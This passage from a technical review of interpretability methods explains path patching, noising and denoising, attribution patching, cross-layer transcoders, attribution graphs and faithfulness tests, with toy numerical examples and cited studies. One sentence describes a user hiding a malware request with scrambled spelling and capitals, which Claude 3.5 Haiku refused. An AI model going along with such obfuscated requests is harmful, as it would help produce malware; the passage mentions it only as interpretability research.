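The evidence for this matching is weaker in other models. In Gemma 3 12B, changing the query caused a switch in 4% of cases, while a random edit caused one in 8%. In the two Llama models, the keys accounted for most of the effect, and changing the query as well did not cancel it. So a similar chain of heads may work through different inputs in different models.

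### A variant that measures the total effect

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied how five models choose premises and rules in logic problems. They also changed a sender, recorded the receiver and patched only the receiver into another run, but they did not freeze the other components.

In the invented example, this gives 0.9 for the effect of A on C, and it would give the same number if A acted only through B. Nguyen and colleagues state that their score "does not establish direct communication between the two heads". They also note that the receiver's own effect on the output limits the score, so it favours pairs with influential receivers. Their graph for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has an arrow from head 2 in layer 10 to head 23 in layer 14, but the influence may pass through any number of components in layers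 10 to 14.

### Noising and denoising

Wang and colleagues used noising, which puts activations from an altered input into a run on the original, or clean, input. Denoising puts activations from the clean input into a run on the altered one. Noising tests necessity, as ablating a feature does, and denoising tests sufficiency, as copying a feature in does, so the two methods can produce different circuits from the same model.

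Suppose the features "Texas" and "capital" both have an activation of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one, and "say Austin" depends on both. We patch only "Texas".

| How "say Austin" combines its inputs | Fall after noising | Rise after denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND: active only if both are | 1 | 0 |
| OR: active if either is | 0 | 1 |
| Sum: half from each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that noising recovers all the inputs to AND gates and sums but not to OR gates, while denoising recovers all the inputs to OR gates and sums but not to AND gates. They therefore run both and compare the resulting circuits. A link found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising to an OR gate, and one found by both to a sum. This works only if the two searches are about equally strict, because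 otherwise some sums look like AND or OR gates.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the general relation. For a component $M$, let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the output on the clean input $a$ with $M$ taken from the altered input $a'$. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

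The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the table, it is 1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate and 0 for the sum.

On the indirect-object task, the rankings of heads by noising and by denoising correlated at only 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium when the altered prompts used unrelated names. When the altered prompts only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.919, because the activations differed less between the two runs.

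Noising can miss the backup heads because of negative interaction. Denoising gives the duplicate-token and previous-token heads scores near zero because they matter only when other heads are active too. A researcher who used only denoising on single heads could therefore miss the start of the chain that Wang and colleagues traced.

Heimersheim and Nanda show that denoising and noising also differ when applied to paths. In their imagined model, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising can recover the answer by restoring only the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron. To preserve the answer, noising must also leave the path from the head to the neuron untouched. Denoising can therefore identify paths that are enough to restore the answer while missing a link that helps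 produce it.

### Links between sparse features

Path patching takes a lot of compute with sparse features because there are so many possible pairs. The models Oh and Demberg studied had only a few hundred heads each, but the most demanding run, on Gemma 3 12B, still took about 16 hours on one GPU.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use gradients instead. They rewrite the activations of each attention block, MLP and residual stream as SAE features plus an error term, and treat all of these as nodes in a graph. For an outcome $m$, such as the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is", they can estimate the effect of patching a node $a$ as

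$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Attribution patching uses the gradient, which measures how fast the outcome changes when $a$ changes slightly, under the assumption that this rate stays constant for larger changes.

To estimate a direct link from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$, Marks and colleagues subtract the routes through any intermediate nodes $k$:

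$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{u\to d} = \nabla_d m\,\Big(\nabla_u d - \sum_k \nabla_k d\,\nabla_u k\Big)(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

In the invented example, the full gradient of C with respect to A is 0.9. The route through B accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of this, which leaves a direct effect of 0.5, the same value that path patching gives.

The method produced a graph with two routes when applied to Pythia-70M on sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". In one route, features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the end of the clause help move this information to the last word. The graph had 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand, but it accounted for only 21% of the model's performance, so much of the mechanism lies outside it.

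### What the gradient saves and misses

A 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP\**). Patching them one at a time would take a forward pass for each, but attribution patching estimates all their effects on the output with two forward passes and one backward pass.

The gradient method also greatly reduces the computation needed for links. If 134 features are active at each of two layers, there are 17,956 possible pairs, and path patching needs a separate final run for each. The gradient method needs only about 134 backward passes, one for each later feature. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to choose candidates and then actually patching the strongest ones. This removes false positives but can't recover links that the estimates missed.

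Kramár and colleagues identify two common reasons for such misses. One is saturation, where a nonlinear function has flattened out. Suppose an attention weight is a sigmoid function of a score, which is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the altered one. The weight falls by 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.119. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.02. They fix this for queries and keys by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the steps after them.

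A more general remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues use, the estimate in this example is 0.91. They found that simple attribution patching was usually accurate for SAE features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better. For the same reason, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses a version of integrated gradients for links between components.

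Gradient-based estimates can also be badly wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total effect is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% would give an estimated total of 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer's gradient is equivalent to freezing its output, which is the main idea of path patching, and it helps find components whose direct and indirect effects oppose each other.

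## How attribution graphs draw their arrows

Attribution patching estimates influence from a gradient, which can be misleading where a nonlinear function flattens out. Attribution graphs avoid this by rewriting the model for each prompt so that every direct influence between two features is linear. To do this, Ameisen and colleagues train sparse features to replace the MLPs, add back what these features miss on the prompt, and freeze the other nonlinear parts of the model.

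### Building the replacement model

The stand-in for the MLPs is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). At each layer $\ell$, it reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ and computes feature activations $a^\ell$. It then predicts the output of that layer's MLP from the features of that layer and all the layers below:

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

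JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each feature has one input vector, called its encoder vector, and a separate output vector, called a decoder vector, for every layer it writes to. Training reduces the squared prediction error across all layers, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. Its normalised prediction error was about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token and an error of 21.7%.

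The replacement model substitutes the CLT for all the MLPs at once. An error at one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer version on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's about half the time.

A graph of a particular prompt needs a closer match to the original model, so it uses a local replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this model adds an error term to each transcoder's output, which is the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction. It also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt. The result behaves exactly like the original model, but only on that prompt, because the error terms would be wrong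 for any other.

Freezing the normalisation denominators removes a real but diffuse form of influence. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so anything that makes the vector longer weakens everything else in it. Suppose one feature contributes 3 along one axis and another contributes 4 along a perpendicular axis. The vector has length 5, so the first feature's value after division is 0.6. Without the second feature, it would be 1. If the denominator is frozen at 5, the value stays at 0.6 even when the second feature is removed, so the second feature seems to have no effect on the first.

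Freezing attention has a larger drawback. The heads still copy content between positions, but with fixed attention weights, so the graph can show what a head copied without showing why it attended to the position it copied from.

### From weights to arrows

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the candidate next tokens. The arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the size

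$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^{\top}J^{\ell}\,e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^\ell$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J^\ell$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a signal from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position and layer. It leaves out the later MLPs because any influence through them passes through other features, which have their own arrows.

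On the prompt where A ("Dallas") is 1 and B ("Texas") is 0.8, the invented example has three arrows between features:

| Arrow | Source activation | Weight | Size of arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → "Texas" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Dallas" → "say Austin" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Texas" → "say Austin" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The arrows into C ("say Austin") add up to its total input, 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The same is true of every feature in a graph, so the arrows fully account for where each feature's input came from. The arrow from "Dallas" to "say Austin" also matches the direct effect measured by path patching.

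An arrow measures a contribution to the target's input before the threshold, which can differ from the effect of removing the source. Suppose "say Austin" has a threshold of 0.6 and an input of 0.9, of which "Texas" contributes 0.4. Without "Texas", the input would be 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation of "say Austin" would fall from 0.9 to zero, although the arrow from "Texas" is only 0.4.

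### Why no arrow points backwards

The formula for an arrow's weight includes only layers between the source and the target, so every arrow between features points from an earlier layer to a later one. If a graph contains an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas", we could have worked out its direction just from the layers the two features are in.

The sizes and routes of the arrows help distinguish an influence of feature A on feature B from a hidden variable driving both, which layer order cannot do. If a hidden variable drives both, the graph would have arrows to A and B from that variable's features or from an error node, with little or nothing between A and B. The graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers still have to perturb the original model to check that it uses the same route.

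Direction is more informative for concepts, because a graph may contain arrows both ways between two groups of features. If the arrows from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features are much larger than those in the other direction, that is a finding about the prompt, but the finding depends on how the researcher groups the features and which transcoder they use. As the Copenhagen prompt showed, a CLT can move a concept's features to an earlier layer and hide arrows that a per-layer graph would contain. A CLT feature's layer therefore depends partly on how the CLT was trained, and the order of two concepts may change with a different transcoder.

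### Indirect influence and pruning

Most features affect the output through other features, so Ameisen and colleagues also compute influence along all paths. They take the absolute value of every arrow and divide it by the total for its target, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its shares. If the matrix $S$ contains the shares, the influence along all paths is

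$$S+S^2+S^3+\cdots=(I-S)^{-1}-I$$

where $S$ covers paths of one arrow, $S^2$ covers paths of two, and so on. The sum is finite because no path can loop back to an earlier node.

In the invented example, "Dallas" directly supplies 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the input to "say Austin". "Texas" supplies the other 44% and gets all of its input from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is therefore 0.56 + 1 × 0.44 = 1, so all of the input to "say Austin" traces back to "Dallas".

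Because this score uses absolute values, it can't show when two routes cancel. If "Texas" suppressed "say Austin" with an arrow of −0.4, "Dallas" would raise "say Austin" by only 0.1 overall, but its influence score would still be 1.

A full graph of even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, enough to account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then keeps the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. On one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27.

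Because attribution graphs are pruned, a missing arrow is only weak evidence that one feature doesn't influence another. "Dallas" may strongly activate "Texas", but if "Texas" has little effect on the next token, the pruned graph will omit "Texas" and the arrow leading to it. A researcher who wants to know what "Texas" depends on would need to trace back from that feature instead of from the output.

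### Weights that hold across prompts

A replication report by several research groups, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. For a more general picture, we can look at the part of each weight that doesn't depend on the prompt.

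If two features are at the same position, the source can reach the target through the residual stream without any attention head. The strength of that route is the inner product of what the source writes and what the target reads, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight:

$$V_{st}=\Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} d_s^{\ell},\; e_t\Big\rangle$$

Many virtual weights are large even though they serve no purpose, because feature directions in the residual stream overlap. For example, three features in a two-dimensional space fit best when they are 120 degrees apart. Each pair then has an inner product of −0.5, even if the three concepts are unrelated. Researchers call the resulting virtual weights interference weights.

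In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the effect in a toy model that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained it twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two models were unrelated. They say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference. A graph of one prompt includes only active features, so a large weight between features that are never active together can't appear in it.

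*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found the same problem in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other large weights were sometimes useful and sometimes harmful, so size alone was a poor guide to whether a weight helped. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 0.01 nats.

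Even a weight between features that are active together can mislead if another route cancels it. One feature in the same model is active on newlines, but its largest positive weights come from token positions. The position signal also reaches the feature through attention, with roughly the opposite effect, so the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. Someone who looked only at the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

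To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose the "Dallas" feature has virtual weights to three later features, and every feature has an activation of 1 when active. The fraction in the formula is then the share of the target's active tokens on which "Dallas" is also active.

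| Target | Virtual weight from "Dallas" | Share of active tokens with "Dallas" | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew script | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "Texas" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Football | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |

The correction removes the meaningless link to Hebrew script, but it also ranks football above "Texas", even though "Texas" has twice the virtual weight. Dallas and football may occur together in the text because of the Dallas Cowboys. The average of $a_s a_t$ is the same whichever feature we call the source, so the correction brings back undirected statistics, which the virtual weights don't use. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights became strong after the correction.

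The correction also hides inhibition. If one feature always keeps another inactive, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero no matter how strong the inhibition is.

Another approach is to restrict the analysis to a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for sums of two numbers below 100, keeping only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible prompts. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5 received input from a feature for 6 + 9 and another for 7 + 8.

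### Errors and inactive features

The error terms make the local replacement model match the original, but they have no incoming arrows, so we can't trace influence back through them. Suppose the transcoder had no "Texas" feature. The 0.4 that "Texas" contributed to "say Austin" would come from an error node, and the link from "Dallas" to "Texas" would disappear. We could trace only 56% of the input to "say Austin" back to "Dallas", instead of all of it.

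The replacement score measures this loss as the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient and gives credit for each important node whose immediate inputs are mostly features. In one example, the 18-layer model completes a prompt ending "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The CLT graph for this prompt had a replacement score of 0.61, and the per-layer graph had 0.37. Their completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

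In a harder case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal features came from.

Newer transcoders leave less of the model's computation unexplained. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduced an open-source library for training CLTs and reported replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) allowed the number of active features to vary between layers, which raised the replacement score by another 0.04 for the same total number of features.

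These scores also depend on how many features are active. In the same comparison, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score, because its 452 active features per token gave the graph more paths.

A high replacement score also doesn't guarantee that the transcoders could run the model without their error terms. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the score as a measure of reconstruction, and judges replacement by how closely the output matches the original model's when the transcoders run the whole model. These two measures can move in opposite directions. In the multi-group replication report, further training brought the output of GPT-2's replacement model closer to the original model's, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

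Attribution graphs omit inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that become inactive when the model recognises a name. This suppression matters for the answer to a prompt about Michael Jordan, but the suppressed features have no nodes and so no arrows. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin", where the features stayed active. A graph can show weaker inhibition, as when basketball features lower the score of "football" as the next word, but it omits a fully suppressed feature unless the researcher already suspects its role and adds it by hand.

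### Where attention patterns come from

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong arrows to the output from "Sally" features at the earlier mention. These arrows are correct but explain little. The model has to find the word that followed "Aunt" last time, and the graph doesn't show how it does this because the graph is built with the result of that search held fixed.

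The problem was worse for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answered "B". The graph traced this answer to features on the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because the model used that information to direct attention to option B.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this step. A head's attention score is a product of the residual streams at the query and key positions. They write each residual stream as a sum of SAE features and multiply out the product:

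$$\text{score}=x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,\big(v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j\big)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the query and key positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head. The sum has one term for each pair of features, so if 100 features are active at each position, a single head has 10,000 terms for that pair of positions.

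### A joint influence in numbers

Suppose a head at "is" can attend to "Dallas" or to one other position, which has a score of 0. A "capital" feature at "is" and a "place name" feature at "Dallas" both have an activation of 1, and their pair has a coefficient of 2, so "Dallas" has a score of 2. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights, so the weight on "Dallas" is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88.

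| "Capital" at "is" | "Place name" at "Dallas" | Score for "Dallas" | Attention to "Dallas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing either feature lowers the score by 2, and so does removing both. If we gave each feature an arrow equal to the effect of removing it, the arrows would add up to 4, twice the actual score. Splitting the 2 equally would make the total correct, but it would wrongly suggest that each feature could contribute 1 by itself. The features affect the score only together, so a graph needs an arrow that starts from both.

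Suppose the head also copies a "Texas" feature with an activation of 1 from "Dallas" to "is". The original method would draw an arrow of 0.88 from "Texas" to a feature that reads it there. But without "capital" or "place name", "Texas" would contribute only 0.50. The other 0.38 depends on those two features, and the method draws no arrows for that influence.

The attention on "Dallas" depends on the other position's score as well as on the pair. If that score rose to 2, the weight on "Dallas" would fall to 0.50, even though "capital" and "place name" still contributed 2. Kamath and colleagues calculate the contributions at every position but have no automatic way to identify the competing positions that matter.

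### Linking attention to the graph

To use these attributions, a researcher also needs to know which attention heads carry the influence each arrow represents. A signal between features several layers apart can pass through many combinations of heads. With 16 heads per layer and the option to skip any layer, there are 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, routes through five layers, not counting the different token positions a route can pass through.

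Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features in the residual stream after every layer, so that an arrow crosses only one layer at a time. They can then divide the attention part of each arrow among the heads:

$$\sum_h a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}O_hV_h\,v_s\big)\cdot \mathrm{attention}_h$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices that a head uses to read and write content. The drawback is that the real MLPs now lie between the features, so influence through them is no longer linear. The arrows may be harder to interpret and more specific to the prompt than those in a transcoder graph.

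For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the extended method revealed two steps. At the first "Sally", heads that pair first names with preceding titles bring over the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the keys of 3–10% of the heads. This did not change what any head copied, but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead.

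For the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features were active on the tokens of option B. Certain attention heads tend to attend to such features in any context, but do so more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Suppressing the features on B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. How the model identified 1945 as correct remained unclear, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

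In another example, the choice of head mattered more than the content of the features. The model says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. For both questions, features at the colour word received strong input from similar features at "banana", but through different heads. One group of heads attends when the colour fits the object, and another when it doesn't. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one, only in the queries of these heads, changed the answer from yes to no. An ordinary graph would have similar arrows for both questions and would not show that the heads differed.

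### Fewer pairs and separate attention nodes

There are so many possible pairs that the method would be hard to use if most of them mattered. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calculated the coefficients for features active at two positions in a text and found that few were large, with one pair far stronger than the rest. This is only one example, but *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found a similar pattern in a model retrained to use sparse attention, where five key–query pairs accounted for 80% of the attribution from "large" features to the output "small". The "opposite" features acted mainly on the keys, so they helped produce the answer by changing where the model attended.

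Researchers can also look for such influences without running any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, project each feature's output direction through the query and key matrices of the next layer. This shows whether the feature changes where its position attends or how much attention that position attracts. They point out that a feature can direct attention in a precise way without corresponding to any recognisable word. These projections are virtual weights for attention, so they may also include interference.

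Fudan University's OpenMOSS team gives attention its own nodes. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides the team's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which use sparse replacements for both the attention heads and the MLPs. Each attention node lists the query and key features that contribute most to it, individually and in pairs.

### Signals that heads write and read

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, explain attention without a trained dictionary. They look for "signals", components of the residual stream that earlier parts of the model write and that cause a head to attend to a particular token. The directions come from the head itself. Its query–key matrix can be split into paired directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$, so that

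$$\text{score}=\sum_k (x_q\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_k)$$

where $x_q$ and, in the last factor, $x_k$ are again the residual streams at the query and key positions. Each term pairs one direction in the query with one in the key, which usually leaves far fewer terms than there are pairs of SAE features.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved the method by taking the competition between positions into account. For each head and pair of tokens, their version works as follows:

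1. Split the residual stream at one of the two positions into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Project each output onto each of the head's directions to get a list of candidate signals.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal raises the actual attention weight.
4. Remove the strongest signals one at a time, recalculating the attention weight after each, until it falls below a threshold.

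The method selects signals for the query and the key separately, then repeats the process for any earlier heads that wrote the selected signals. On Gemma-2 2B's version of the Mary-and-John task, the average circuit shrank from 7,086 links to 215. As in attribution graphs, the links can only run from earlier components to later ones. The removal step tests whether each set of signals is needed for a head's attention, but not whether that attention matters for the answer.

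The signals are also hard to interpret in larger models. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then checked whether the description fitted text that activated the signal better than it fitted random text. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. When they traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma, heads first moved information about "state" to the word "containing", and later matched "containing" with "Dallas". One of the signals at "Dallas" had the vague label "predictable continuations". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also finds matching query and key features without SAEs or any further training.

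### From one prompt to a rule about a head

An explanation of a head's attention on one prompt may not describe what the head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined the head that had helped select the multiple-choice answer and found that none of the text on which it was most active involved multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to have a broader role, finding content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, though they were not fully convinced that this was a single behaviour.

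Another head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its feature pairs suggested that it would work for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

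## When an attribution graph disagrees with the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Error terms make this model match the original on the prompt, even if its features take different steps to get there. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. To learn whether the two models work the same way, researchers have to make the same change inside both and compare the effects. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which those effects agree.

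### Patching a feature that writes to many layers

A CLT feature is awkward to edit because it writes to many layers. Subtracting its contribution at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose that the MLP in layer 5 writes 1 unit along a "Texas" direction, and the MLP in layer 6 reads that unit and writes another. A CLT might represent both with one feature that writes 1 unit at each layer. If we subtract the first unit, layer 6 no longer reads it and writes 0. Subtracting the second unit then brings layer 6's output to −1. The total falls from 2 to −1, a drop of 3, even though the feature contributed only 2.

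Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every MLP output and attention pattern.
2. Choose a range of layers. At each layer in the range, add the change in the feature's contribution to the saved MLP output.
3. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range clamped to these edited values and the attention patterns frozen.
4. Let the MLPs after the range compute as usual, and measure the later features and the output.

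In the example, this sets both MLP outputs to 0, so the total falls by 2, as it should. But no MLP inside the range can react to the edit. If the range covers every layer, the experiment no longer tests how the model responds. If the range is short, the edit leaves out whatever the feature writes to later layers.

The best place to end the range depends on where the next features in the chain are. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer research model completes with "DAG", the "Analytics" features act mostly through "say DAG" and similar features in layers 13 and above. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off as the range's end approached layer 13, then shrink as the range began to cover those later features.

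Iterative patching removes the restriction by recomputing the transcoder features inside the range, so each can respond to changes in earlier ones. This captures the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but the transcoders have to encode and decode the activity repeatedly, and their errors can cascade. The knock-on effects also come from the replacement model, which is what we are trying to check. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph.

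### A prediction that cannot fail

Suppose A ("Dallas") is a feature in layer 4 that writes only to layers 4 to 7, B ("Texas") is in layer 8, and C ("say Austin") is in layer 12. We ablate A on a prompt where its activation is 1, using two different ranges.

| Clamped layers | Change in B | Change in C | MLPs that can react before C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 | −0.8 | −0.9 if the graph is right | Layers 8 to 11 |
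| 4 to 11 | −0.8 | −0.5 | None |

The change in B must be −0.8 in both rows. With attention frozen and the MLPs between A and B clamped, the change in B's input depends only on what A writes, what B reads and the fixed route between them, and the graph's arrow comes from the same calculation. In the second row, the fall of 0.5 in C likewise repeats the direct arrow from A to C.

Ameisen and colleagues make this point about their own experiments. If a graph has a chain from A to B to C and we inhibit A, we get the effect on B automatically. The informative results are the effects on C and the output. In the first row, the original model's MLPs must pass on the change in B, and they might not do so in the way the graph implies.

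Someone testing direction might suppress "Dallas", see "Texas" fall, and conclude that the experiment confirmed the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas", when it may only have repeated the sum that produced the arrow. To test the arrow, we would have to let some of the MLPs between the two features run.

### How well the predictions hold

To check influence between features, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. They clamped the feature's own layer and the next two, and measured the relative change in each later feature. The rank correlation between these changes and the graphs' influence scores was 0.72. In the three graphs they plotted, few pairs had a large predicted influence but no effect, or a large effect but no predicted influence.

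A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs rank influences sensibly, but it probably overstates how often a chain of arrows is right. Some of the later features were so close to the ablated one that agreement was nearly guaranteed. The comparison also used absolute values, so if the graph showed one feature activating another when it actually suppressed it, that would have counted as a success.

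A second test covered the whole replacement model. It applied the same small change at one token position in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the resulting changes in activity at each later layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, so the two changes pointed about 37 degrees apart. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, as expected for two changes of equal size at that angle.

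The disagreement grew over further layers. The changes diverged more in size than in direction, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect is due to the frozen normalisation denominators. Larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful in direction. PLTs had similar cosine similarities and a smaller error after one layer, but their errors built up slightly faster. Predictions about the next few layers are therefore more trustworthy than predictions about a feature ten layers away.

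The tests of individual graphs are looser. Ameisen and colleagues usually edited whole groups of features, tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. They also often had to reverse features rather than just remove them. In the "DAG" example, reversing the single feature for "A" as the second letter had little effect on the answer until they used a factor of −5.

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95, and its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had used 9 + 9 for the last digit and kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem to be real, but the graph isn't enough to fully predict what happens when one of them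 fails.

### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

In these tests, the graphs were roughly right. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper by Georg Lange and colleagues, describes a more systematic failure, in which a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces a chain from A to B to C with separate arrows from A to B and from A to C.

They demonstrate it in a small network whose steps they chose themselves. It has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true if its two inputs differ, so the expression is true if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first of two MLP layers compares the inputs, and the second combines the results:

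$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

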